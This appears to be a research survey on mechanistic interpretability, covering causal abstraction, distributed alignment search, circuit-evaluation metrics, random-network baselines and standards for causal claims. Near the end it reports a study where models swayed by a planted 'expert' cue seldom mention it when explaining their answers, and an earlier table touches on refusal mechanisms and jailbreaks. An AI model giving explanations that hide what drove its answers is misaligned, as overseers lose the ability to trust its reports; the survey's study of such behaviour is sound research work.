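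$$y_1=\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad y_2=\text{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\quad y_3=x_1+x_2,\quad z=\tfrac12(y_1+y_2+y_3)$$

On the input (5, 2), the three neurons have the values 3, 0 and 7, so the output is 5. Geiger and colleagues reduce the network to a causal model in which $y_1$ and $y_2$ together hold one yes/no value for whether the first number is at least as large as the second. The model outputs the first number if yes and the second if no. They present this as a successful abstraction, and it gives the right answer for every input.

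But it fails an interchange intervention. On (1, 4), $y_1$ and $y_2$ are 0 and 3. If we insert these values into the run on (5, 2), the causal model predicts that the network will output the second number, 2. The network instead computes ½(0 + 3 + 7) and outputs 5 again. The two neurons hold the size of the difference, which the network adds to the sum, so it never chooses between the two numbers as the causal model describes.

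### Finding a variable that has no neurons of its own

In a trained network, *S* may be spread over neurons that also hold something else. Suppose two neurons in the adding network mix *S* with *c*:

$$n_1 = 0.8S - 0.6c, \qquad n_2 = 0.6S + 0.8c$$

The rest of the network recovers the sum from the mixture. Replacing the value of *S* in a run on (1, 2, 3) with its value from (4, 7, 9) should give 14, but swapping $n_1$ alone gives 6.56 and swapping $n_2$ alone gives 19.44. A researcher who tested only single neurons would conclude that the network doesn't compute *S*. If she rotates the coordinates so that *S* has its own axis, swaps the value on that axis and rotates back, the network outputs 14.

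Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for this rotation automatically. If *R* is the rotation and *P* keeps only the coordinates assigned to *S*, the activation after the swap is

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + R^\top P R\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

The researcher chooses the causal model, the layer and the number of coordinates. Gradient descent then adjusts *R*, while the network's weights stay fixed, to make the network's answers after many swaps match the causal model's predictions as closely as possible. With one coordinate, the method is the directional patch that Makelov and colleagues studied, so their warning about dormant directions applies.

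### Where the other methods fit

Geiger and colleagues treat most of the field's methods as special cases of this theory. Path patching is an interchange intervention in which only chosen components receive the altered value. Ablation corresponds to a causal model with three variables: the input, the output and a yes/no variable for whether the component is intact. Because no variable in that model stands for the information itself, ablation can show that a network uses a concept but not how.

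| Method | Place in the theory | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | An interchange intervention | What the activation holds, unless a causal model predicts the new output |
| Ablation | A yes/no variable for whether a component is intact | How the network uses the component |
| Testing a circuit | A yes/no variable for whether everything outside the circuit is intact | What the parts of the circuit compute |
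| Principal component analysis | A rotation | Whether any coordinate matches a variable |
| Sparse autoencoder | A change of coordinates, exact only if reconstruction is perfect | Whether a feature matches a variable, and what the error contains |
| Probe | A candidate translation from an activation to a variable's value | Whether later layers use the value |

Probes can catch a mistake that a high IIA misses. Suppose a researcher's causal model has a location holding *a* and *b* separately, when it holds only their sum. Under that model, swapping both numbers from (4, 7, 9) into (1, 2, 3) should give 4 + 7 + 3 = 14, and the network will answer 14. Every other swap will match too, so the IIA is perfect even though the causal model is wrong. A probe would expose the error, because it could not recover *a* from the sum alone. The strict definition of causal abstraction also rules this case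 out, since inputs with the same activation would need different translations, but researchers who compute only the IIA do not check that.

The theory also helps explain why faithfulness scores vary so much. A score depends on how the researcher compares the two states, which interventions she includes, and how she summarises the results. For example, IIA counts exact matches in the answer, while the logit-based scores used for circuits measure a distance. The ablation differences that Miller and colleagues criticised are differences in which interventions researchers include.

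### Causal scrubbing

Chan and colleagues introduced a related test, causal scrubbing, in 2022. Researchers replace an activation with one from another input on which the variable has the same value, and predict that the model's behaviour will stay the same. In an interchange intervention, they change the variable and predict the new answer.

In the adding network, *S* is 3 on both (1, 2, 3) and (3, 0, 8). If the location holds *S*, moving its activation from the second input to the first should leave the answer at 6. If it holds *b* + *c*, the answer becomes 1 + 8 = 9. Scrubbing also replaces everything irrelevant under the hypothesis with activations from random inputs. It works back through the network until it has intervened on every connection. The score is the share of the original performance that remains.

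Scrubbing is therefore a stricter test of whether a hypothesis has left something out than swapping *S* alone, which leaves the rest of the network untouched. But it uses the causal model only to decide which inputs are interchangeable. Geiger and colleagues point out that scrubbing never intervenes on the causal model, so it does not test whether changing *S* has the predicted effect. It would also miss the mistake about *a* and *b*, because inputs that agree on both numbers always agree on their sum.

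### Any algorithm can fit

DAS searches among rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this freedom makes the definition almost trivial. If a network and an algorithm both solve a task, some invertible map aligns them perfectly on all interchange interventions.

The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that each layer's activation still identifies the input. It also assumes that, for every possible output, each layer has some activation that produces it, and that the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues show that activations in transformers with random starting weights almost always identify the input, if we ignore rounding.

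One peculiar algorithm for adding three numbers computes *D* = *a* − *b* and then *D* + 2*b* + *c*. Taking *D* from (4, 7, 9) into (1, 2, 3) should give −3 + 4 + 3 = 4. The adding network can output 4 after this swap even if it never computes *a* − *b*, provided its activation identifies the input. The swapped coordinates need not match any real input, so the map can send them to whichever activation makes the later layers output 4. The map is then doing the algorithm's computation, much as a powerful probe can compute a label itself.

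Sutter and colleagues then tested whether training can find such maps. One task was to answer "yes" if two pairs of objects both match or both don't. With rotations, the intermediate step of checking whether the first pair matches was easy to find in the early layers of a small trained network and much harder to find in the third. With flexible nonlinear maps, the IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so the apparent evidence about the step's location disappeared. The most flexible map also exceeded 80% IIA on a network with random weights.

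For one algorithm, which begins by copying the first object, IIA stayed near 50% with every map. Further experiments suggested that the activations contained the object's identity but the map was too small to use it, which would mean that this result is not an exception to the theorem.

The other task was a version of the Mary and John task, with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters for an algorithm with one intermediate variable, whether the giver was named first or second. This was a sensible algorithm to look for because Wang and colleagues had found that S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 pass on this kind of positional information.

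Only the two larger models could do the task after training, but nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm with every model. Before training, when the weights were random, the alignment was perfect at every model size. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the largest nonlinear map had a nearly perfect IIA from the start. The IIA of rotations roughly followed the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only once the model had finished training.

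### Limits on the map

The obvious response is to allow only rotations, which Sutter and colleagues recommend when there is reason to believe that the model represents the variable linearly. Rotations can still isolate some curved representations. Haiku represents the character count along a twisting curve, but the curve lies almost entirely in six dimensions, and a rotation can separate those six from the rest.

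Geiger and colleagues are reluctant to build the restriction into the theory because a model might store some variables in ways that no rotation can isolate. They would instead treat each choice of units as a hypothesis to test. That is reasonable, but if the test is whether IIA is high, a flexible enough map will pass whether or not the hypothesis is true. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, even rotations sometimes had an IIA higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that those rotations had learned part of the task.

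A better test is whether the map works on unfamiliar cases. In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained the map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, and the IIA was low. This is consistent with their theorem, which proves that a perfect map exists but not that a map trained on limited data will generalise. The usual test on new sentences would not have revealed this failure, because the maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names.

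Researchers can also fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights and compare the scores. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks follow similar reasoning, and Sutter and colleagues note that others have adapted them for causal abstraction. But the comparison doesn't show how to trade accuracy against complexity, a question probing researchers debated but didn't resolve.

The theorem therefore shows that perfect IIA is not enough to identify an algorithm. It weakens a claim much less when the claim is based on a rotation that works on new names and fails on a random network.

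### Many explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found a different problem, which arises even without elaborate maps. They asked whether only one explanation of a network meets the field's usual criteria. Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if the data and assumptions determine its value, and Méloux and colleagues apply the term to explanations in the same way.

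They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to enumerate its circuits and test each one. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for every way to label a circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched their activations. Each circuit had 535.8 valid sets of labels on average, which makes about 45,500 explanations in total.

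They also started from the other end, with two algorithms for XOR:

$$(A \text{ or } B) \text{ and not } (A \text{ and } B) \qquad\qquad (A \text{ and not } B) \text{ or } (B \text{ and not } A)$$

Both algorithms could be aligned with the same network, in 159 different ways in total, each with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. So even with the behaviour and the criterion fixed, the evidence did not determine which algorithm the network implemented or where.

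As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

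These counts probably overstate the real disagreement. Two circuits count as different even if one is the other plus a harmless connection. The labels also treat each neuron as a logic gate. For example, a neuron whose activation is *A* + *B* can take the values 0, 1 or 2. With a threshold between 0 and 1, it computes "A or B", and with a threshold between 1 and 2, it computes "A and B". Both labels fit its activations, but it would be simpler and more accurate to say that the neuron holds the sum. Some of the 45,500 explanations may be coarse descriptions of the same computation.

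Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity could not single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different algorithm. They suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and requiring researchers to show that the parts they leave out have no causal role. Such criteria would test the 85 circuits more strictly, because each was judged only by what it did alone.

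It is unclear how far the result applies to language models. The experiments with several gates suggest that a large model trained on varied text has less freedom in how it performs any one task. But a large model also has far more components, and in those experiments the count grew with model size. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should have to explain why.

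### Dividing the weights

Most methods in this theory divide up activations. An alternative is to divide the weights, which perform the computation and stay the same for every input. If *W* is a weight matrix, the aim is to write it as a sum of simpler parts,

$$W = W_1 + W_2 + \dots + W_K$$

so that the network needs only a few of the parts on any given input. The ten directions in Nanda and colleagues' modular-addition network are a similar case. Because the parts add up to the original weights, there is no unexplained remainder like the error term of a sparse autoencoder.

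A matrix has many such decompositions, so the requirement that few parts are active matters. Take a layer that copies two numbers unchanged:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

If the inputs are always (1, 0) or (0, 1), the decomposition in the middle needs one part at a time and the one on the right needs both. If the inputs are (1, 1) or (1, −1), the reverse is true. So the preferred decomposition still depends on the data, and a researcher who chooses unrepresentative inputs could divide the weights in the wrong place.

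This approach is more an alternative to sparse autoencoders than to causal abstraction. To learn what a part does, researchers still have to remove it and compare the effect with a prediction. Geiger and colleagues' version of causal abstraction covers such removals because it lets researchers change the rule that computes a value as well as the value itself.

### Marr's levels

A looser way to relate the methods comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who in 1982 distinguished three levels of explanation for information-processing systems.

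| Level | Question | In the adding network | Methods that mostly address it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the system compute, and why? | The sum of three numbers | Tests of the model's answers |
| Algorithmic | Which representations and steps does it use? | *S* = *a* + *b*, then *S* + *c* | Interchange interventions, probes for proposed variables |
| Implementational | What carries out the steps? | Two neurons that mix *S* and *c* | Patching of heads and neurons, analysis of weights |

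On this view, two explanations at different levels can both be right. The clock and pizza networks solve the same problem with different algorithms. The GPT-2-style models that He and colleagues compared may well share an algorithm but implement it with different numbers of heads. People arguing about whether those models work "in the same way" could not settle the question until they agreed on a level.

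Unlike Marr's scheme, causal abstraction makes the relation between levels precise enough to test. Geiger and colleagues present their theory as a way to connect explanations at the algorithmic level with a network's internal workings. But separating the levels does not remove the conflicts that Méloux and colleagues found, because the two XOR algorithms both describe the same network at the algorithmic level.

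### Does the field need one account?

In late 2025, researchers debated what mechanistic interpretability should aim for. Neel Nanda, who led the modular-addition study, and colleagues argued for pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers work on real models and judge methods by empirical feedback, even if the resulting understanding is partial. Leo Gao defended ambitious interpretability, a long-term attempt to find circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Barez and colleagues include both among six research orientations, and associate the pragmatic one with safety interventions developed on proxy tasks.

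The pragmatic case is strongest where theoretical measures can be falsely reassuring. A network with random weights can reach perfect interchange intervention accuracy, but it can't pass a test of whether a detector catches a misbehaving model on new prompts. Such a test also lets researchers compare a probe with a sparse autoencoder without first agreeing on what a feature is. Méloux and colleagues similarly argue that if two explanations predict behaviour equally well and are equally useful for controlling it, a user may not need to know which is true.

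Its weakness is the choice of test. A probe can do well on a proxy task by using a cue, such as the telltale first word of Donnelly and colleagues' BBH prompts, that is absent in the cases that matter. Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of proxies among the field's open problems.

Gao argues that deeper understanding is more likely to remain valid when models change. A detector that works on one model comes with no explanation of why it works, so its users can't tell in advance whether retraining will break it. Understanding a mechanism can also help with unfamiliar cases. For example, Gurnee and colleagues used their knowledge of a mechanism to find a string that disrupts line breaking.

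But "necessary and sufficient" is a hard standard to meet in a network with backups, where either of two circuits may be sufficient and neither necessary. Méloux and colleagues' results also suggest that several circuits may meet a given standard of sufficiency, so finding one may not complete the explanation.

Pluralists in the philosophy of science doubt that we should expect a single account. They hold that the world is too complex for one explanation to cover everything, and that explanations can coexist because they serve different goals or simplify in different ways. In the line-breaking study, for example, two descriptions were useful for different parts of the work. The features were easier to trace through the model, while the curve made it clearer how an attention head compares the character count with the line's width.

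Pluralism does not resolve every disagreement, though. Méloux and colleagues deliberately held the goal and the type of simplification fixed, so their explanations did compete. In physics, competing formulations can make identical predictions, as the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics do, and Méloux and colleagues suggest that interpretability researchers may also have to accept some ambiguity. In a neural network, however, researchers can intervene on any internal value, so they should look for an intervention on which two explanations disagree before concluding that none exists. For the adding network, replacing (4, 5, 6) with (4, 7, 9) was such an intervention.

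A common language is therefore more useful than a single preferred explanation. Causal abstraction provides much of that language because it requires researchers to state which variables they propose, where the model represents them and what should happen when their values are swapped. Researchers still have to choose the variables and decide how flexible the map between them and the model's activations should be. A team that only needs to detect a problem can often do without causal abstraction, but a team that claims to know which algorithm a model uses has to make those predictions in some form.

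## What must a combination of methods show to support a mechanistic claim?

Showing that a model holds some information takes less evidence than showing which algorithm it runs. Joshi and colleagues match claims to evidence using Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder of causal questions, where evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next. The first rung, association, covers whether two things vary together. The second, intervention, covers whether changing one changes the other. The third covers counterfactuals, such as whether a particular event would have turned out differently.

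Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests. (A jailbreak is a prompt written to get round such refusals.)

| Rung | What the researcher does | What she can claim | What she cannot yet claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Predicts from a layer's activations whether the model refused | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Replaces the activation and measures the refusal rate | Changing this activation changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the change will work on new jailbreaks |
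| Counterfactual | Takes one jailbreak that succeeded and finds a change that would have made the model refuse | That change would have caused a refusal in this run | The same change works on other prompts |

The upper two rungs differ because the same average can result from different effects on individual prompts. Suppose an intervention raises the number of refusals from 40 to 60 on 100 prompts. It may have turned 20 answers into refusals, or it may have turned 40 answers into refusals and 20 refusals into answers. In the second case, it made the model less safe on a fifth of the prompts.

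Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for simple edits, because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without an edit and compare the results. The warning applies better to counterfactuals about concepts. To find out whether the model would have refused if it had recognised a request as harmful, the researcher would need to know which change to the activation amounts to recognising harm.

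Joshi and colleagues also argue that researchers often state their results one rung too high. For example, ablating a circuit may change the model's behaviour on the tested prompts, which shows the effect of one intervention. Researchers then call the circuit the key mediator of the behaviour, a claim that would require ruling out other circuits.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged their Mary and John circuit by three criteria, all of which use interventions:

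$$\text{Faithfulness:}\quad |F(M)-F(C)| \text{ is small}$$

$$\text{Completeness:}\quad |F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)| \text{ is small for every } K\subseteq C$$

$$\text{Minimality:}\quad \text{for every } v \text{ in } C,\; |F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)| \text{ is large for some } K\subseteq C\setminus\{v\}$$

*M* is the whole model, *C* is the circuit, and *F* is the average logit difference when the researcher ablates everything outside the set in brackets. *K* is a group of components that the researcher also removes. A faithful circuit performs like the model. A complete circuit also performs like the model when *K* is removed from both. In a minimal circuit, every component affects performance for at least one choice of *K*.

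*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a tiny network to show why faithfulness is not enough. The network receives an input *X* of 0 or 1, and two components, A and B, each copy it. The output is 1 if either copy is 1. If B is ablated by setting it to 0, A alone still reproduces every output, and B does the same if A is ablated. Both one-component circuits are therefore perfectly faithful, and no working circuit could be smaller.

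Completeness rules out the circuits that contain only one of the two components. If the researcher removes A from the circuit that contains only A, the output is always 0, but if she removes A from the network, B still produces the right output. The circuit with both components is complete because it matches the network whichever parts she removes. It is also minimal, because removing A changes the output once B has been removed, and the definition requires only one set *K* of other components whose removal makes A matter. Wang and colleagues' version of minimality therefore allows a circuit to include backups, which a simple preference for fewer parts would discard.

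Testing every *K* is difficult because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. Researchers can only sample the subsets or search for ones that fail the test, as Wang and colleagues did with their circuit.

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Barez and colleagues propose simpler scores that apply to any set of components *S*:

$$\text{Necessity} = 1-\frac{\text{score with } S \text{ ablated}}{\text{full score}}, \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = \frac{\text{score with only } S \text{ kept}}{\text{full score}}$$

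$$\text{Specificity} = \frac{|\text{effect of ablating } S \text{ on the target task}|}{\text{sum of the absolute effects on the target and control tasks}}$$

Suppose a model's average logit difference on the names task is 4.0. It falls to 1.0 when a researcher ablates the circuit and is 3.4 when she keeps only the circuit. Ablating the circuit also lowers the score on each of two control tasks by 0.5. Then

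$$\text{Necessity} = 1-\frac{1.0}{4.0}=0.75, \qquad \text{Sufficiency}=\frac{3.4}{4.0}=0.85, \qquad \text{Specificity}=\frac{3.0}{3.0+0.5+0.5}=0.75$$

These look like good results, but they mean little until the researcher knows what a random set of the same size would score. Here are two possibilities:

| | Proposed circuit | Random sets, first model | Random sets, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
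| Score after ablation | 1.0 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| Score with only this set kept | 3.4 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| Necessity | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Sufficiency | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

The circuit is clearly unusual in the first model. In the second, almost any set of the same size would have done nearly as well, which could happen if the "circuit" contains most of the model. Elazar and colleagues had a similar problem when they removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions.

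Specificity scores also need a baseline. An ablation that harms all three tasks equally scores 1/3, so 0.75 is less impressive than it would be if the baseline were 0. The score also depends on how many control tasks the researcher includes, so scores from studies with different controls are not comparable. With ten controls and an effect of 0.5 on each, the same circuit would score 3/(3 + 5) = 0.375.

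The two ratios make sense only if a score of zero means no ability. That is a reasonable assumption for a logit difference, but not for accuracy on a question with two answers, where guessing gives 50%. If ablation reduced accuracy from 100% to 50%, it would have destroyed the ability completely, yet necessity would be only 0.5.

A low necessity score can also occur because backup components take over when the circuit is removed. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

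These three scores cover only causal validity, one of the five dimensions in Barez and colleagues' framework. The others are whether a method's importance scores match measured effects, how much of the behaviour the components explain, whether the findings are stable, and whether the explanation helps people. Barez and colleagues call the amount of behaviour explained "completeness", but Wang and colleagues used the word differently.

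Behavioural coverage, one measure of how much a circuit explains, is the share of inputs on which the circuit has a meaningful effect. An average effect of 3.0 could come from an effect of 3.0 on every input (100% coverage) or from 6.0 on half the inputs and none on the rest (50% coverage).

To measure stability, a researcher can reword an input and see whether the effect *s* changes:

$$\text{Consistency} = 1-\frac{\text{Var}(s)}{\text{average of } s^2}$$

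Consistency is 0.8 if the effects on two wordings are 3.0 and 1.0 (variance 1, average square 5), and 0 if they are 3.0 and −3.0. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds for such scores may lack theoretical grounding and that measuring all five dimensions may require too many resources for large studies.

### Testing against chance

The researcher can turn the comparison with random sets into a statistical test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this formula, where *B* is the number of random comparisons:

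$$p = \frac{1+\text{number of random results at least as good as the observed one}}{B+1}$$

If 2 of 100 random circuits are at least as sufficient as the proposed one, *p* is 3/101, or about 0.03. With 20 random circuits, the lowest possible *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048. A low *p* shows only that the proposed circuit is more sufficient than most random ones, so the researcher should also report by how much.

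Beating random circuits is an easy test for a circuit found by search, because the search chose it for its high score. Researchers should measure the scores on prompts that the search did not use. A harder test is to see what the same search finds in a network that has no mechanism for the task.

The dead salmon in the paper's title comes from a 2009 experiment that illustrates this. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. Some parts of its brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. Similarly, if someone tests 240 combinations of layer and direction at the usual 5% level, about 12 will look significant by chance.

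Correcting for the number of tests would not have solved the problem in the experiments in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The first experiment trained probes on BERT's activations to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and repeated this on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes on every layer of the real model did much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. A network with random weights still gives different words different vectors, so a probe can learn which words go with positive reviews. The real model's advantage grew in later layers, so a larger sample might have shown a significant difference.

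In the second experiment, probes for parts of speech did better on the trained model than on the random copies only in the middle layers. The third tested whether Pythia 160M represents the locations of places. A probe on the starting vectors, before any layer had processed them, predicted latitude and longitude with an R² of about 0.45. After layers with random weights had processed the vectors, the R² fell to about 0.38. The trained layers did better than the random ones, but most of what the probe found was already in the starting vectors.

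The original probe results are still correct, since the information is decodable. But they are weaker evidence of what the trained layers add, because a comparison with guessing also counts structure that was already in the input.

Sparse autoencoders can produce the same kind of result. Researchers often have a language model describe each feature, then score the description by how well it predicts when the feature is active on new text. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to networks with random weights, and Joshi and colleagues note that the scores can still be high. A high score therefore does not show that training produced the feature or that the model uses it.

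Researchers can use baselines other than random weights, such as resetting a single block of layers, shuffling the labels or rotating the activations at random. These checks need no retraining, and some take a single run of the model or less. Each destroys something different, so the choice depends on the claim. For example, rotating the activations tests whether individual neurons are special, but not whether a linear probe can read a property, because the probe can learn the rotated direction.

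### Tests for whole circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed tests for three properties that an ideal circuit would have.

| Test | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | On a random input, the circuit is about as likely to outperform the model as the reverse |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the model's score no longer depends on its original score |
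| Minimality | Removing any connection matters more than removing one from a random path added to the circuit |

They also devised looser tests that compare the circuit with random ones, as in the example above.

A circuit can have a high average score and still fail the strict tests. For example, a circuit that keeps 87% of the logit difference would fail the equivalence test if it scored slightly below the model on nearly every sentence. But the tests start from the assumption that the circuit is ideal and reject it only if there is enough evidence against it, so even a poor circuit may pass if a researcher uses too few examples. A pass is convincing only if the test had enough data to detect a problem.

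Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six published circuits. The two circuits that Tracr compiled from programs behaved as expected. Of the four found in trained models, the induction circuit passed two of the three strict tests, and a circuit that completes documentation in computer code passed the minimality test. None of the four fully met the ideal, but they were far better than random circuits. In two of them, removing 20% of the connections had little effect on how closely the circuit matched the model.

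### Stating the assumptions

A test against chance can show that an effect is real without showing what causes it. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that papers should list the assumptions their causal claims depend on. For activation patching, they name three: the chosen components include every route to the behaviour, the patch does not activate a dormant route, and the output score captures the behaviour of interest. A large effect cannot confirm these assumptions, because a patch that works through a dormant route can also have a large effect.

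An audit of ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing found that none had a section devoted to the assumptions behind its causal claims, although six discussed some of them. Three papers partly tested their assumptions or examined how their conclusions would change if one failed, and the other seven did neither. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separating the score from the assumptions, and another three partly did so.

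The audit covers only ten papers, which Lin and Liu chose deliberately, so it cannot show how common the problem is. Only one person coded the papers, and some of the judgements are questionable. For example, Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers and tested their circuit for completeness, but Lin and Liu write that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the possibility of parallel routes.

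In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated sections, which Lin and Liu consider the most robust result. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't tell whether the body of a paper had such a section. They also often disagreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Between 19 and 26 papers used a score in place of stated assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements.

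The rule they propose does not depend on these numbers. A paper should:

1. state in the abstract whether its claim is causal or only about an association;
2. name the strategy that supports a causal claim, such as patching;
3. list its assumptions and the reasons to believe them;
4. for each main assumption, test it, show how the results would change without it, or say what finding would count against it;
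5. explain what would remain of the conclusions if the main assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu recognise that authors could satisfy this with stock paragraphs, and suggest that reviewers look for real tests. The fourth requirement is therefore the most useful, since a specific test is harder to write than a general caution.

### Three further standards

Even a paper that lists its assumptions can describe a network's steps wrongly. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) sets out axioms for checking an explanation against the network step by step. One axiom limits the error at each step. Another, called prefix replaceability, requires that replacing the network's first few steps with those of the explanation doesn't change the final output by much.

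A combination of methods must test the whole explanation as well as each step, because errors can accumulate. If ten steps are each wrong on 2% of inputs, the whole explanation could be wrong on up to 20%. It must also test the internal values, because a wrong explanation can still match the output. In the adding network described earlier, interchange intervention accuracy was perfect for a causal model that placed *a* and *b* separately at a location that held only their sum. The axioms would expose that mistake because they also compare internal values. But the paper calls the axioms a minimal set that is necessary and may not always be sufficient.

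Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, address what to do when two explanations both seem acceptable. They cite a small network trained on permutations, for which *A Toy Model of Universality* and a later study proposed mechanisms that contradict each other. Drawing on the philosophy of science, they list virtues that should make an explanation more likely to be true. The most important for choosing between explanations are simplicity, success on data that nobody had when they devised the explanation, and being hard to vary. They define an explanation *E* as hard to vary if no small change to it increases

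$$hv(E) = \log(\text{accuracy of } E) - \text{complexity of } E$$

A researcher might claim that an attention head copies names. If the head fails to copy "Sid", she could add an exception for Sid. The new explanation fits the data better but is more complex, and an explanation that allows an exception for every failure predicts very little. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suspect that sparse autoencoders have this weakness, because researchers can keep enlarging the dictionary without a clear reason.

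Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the formula is hard to apply because researchers have not agreed on how to measure complexity. They see promise in compact proofs, which use an explanation of a model to prove a lower bound on the model's accuracy. A better explanation allows a shorter proof or a stronger bound, so both accuracy and simplicity count. Nobody yet knows how to produce useful bounds for much larger models.

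Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, asks researchers to say beforehand which result would count against their claim, and pairs each common kind of evidence with such a result.

| Evidence offered | Another explanation | Result that would undermine the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A few components produce most of the effect | They matter for any text | Equally important components of the same kind and layer recover as much |
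| Patching an activation from another run changes the output | Any activation from another run would | An activation that carries different information has the same effect |
| A direction predicts the information | The model does not use it | A direction fitted to scrambled labels has the same effect |

Eftekharizadeh used these controls to test whether a model's explanation of an answer draws on what caused the answer. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their answers, two of the models mentioned the expert less than 2% of the time, and the third did so 6.4% of the time.

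In Llama 3.2 3B, a set of directions predicted which option the expert had named with an R² of about 0.95. Removing the matching direction from the activation changed how the model began its explanation more than removing a random direction with similar statistics did. But directions fitted with the options scrambled produced 61–76% of the same effect, so most of it came from the fitting and editing procedure rather than from information about the expert's choice.

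Before looking at the test data, Eftekharizadeh required the scrambled directions to account for less than half of the effect, even at the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. None of the three models met this requirement. Eftekharizadeh therefore judged the claim "not established", but did not conclude that the explanations ignore the expert, because the information might affect them by a route the study did not test.

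A fourth, smaller model did pass on one measure, but two problems leave that result in doubt despite the good control. The test set the activation's position along the direction to the value it has when the expert names a different wrong option, rather than removing the direction. In this model, the real and scrambled directions changed the activation by different amounts. Changing the expert's choice also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer, so the model may have responded to the agreement. Eftekharizadeh reported both problems without changing the criterion. The study covers one task and models of up to 8 billion parameters, and its limit of one half is a choice, but the scrambled labels would be easy to use in other studies.

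### From decodable information to an algorithm

The following list combines these proposals with the studies described earlier, and none of the authors endorses it as a whole. It orders claims from weakest to strongest and gives the minimum evidence each would need.

| Claim | Least evidence |
|---|---|
| The information is decodable | A probe succeeds on new inputs, and control labels show that it did not simply memorise |
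| The trained layers made it decodable | The probe does better than the same probe on networks whose layers have random weights |
| Changing this activation changes the behaviour | An intervention works on new prompts and has more effect than random edits of the same size |
| The model uses this information | Setting the information to a chosen value changes the answer as predicted, directions fitted to scrambled labels do not, and a check for dormant routes finds none |
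| These components produce the behaviour | Necessity, sufficiency and specificity far exceed those of random sets, the circuit breaks as the model does, and the result holds for new wordings |
| They do so in these steps | Patching confirms the connections between components, and swapping each intermediate value has the predicted effect |
| This algorithm produces the behaviour | The steps account for the output on a stated range of inputs, rival algorithms fail where their predictions differ, and the same fitting procedure fails on a random network |

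A researcher can show that certain heads matter without knowing what information they carry, but to claim that a model follows particular steps or an algorithm, she must show both. For these stronger claims, she should also triangulate, using methods that rely on different assumptions, so that one faulty assumption can't account for every result.

Not everyone cited here would agree with every part of this list. Eftekharizadeh sets a numerical limit on how much of an effect a control may reproduce, Shi and colleagues let researchers choose how strict the comparison is, and Barez and colleagues expect that thresholds will need to be calibrated from experience. The phrase "far exceed" in the table does not reflect these differences.

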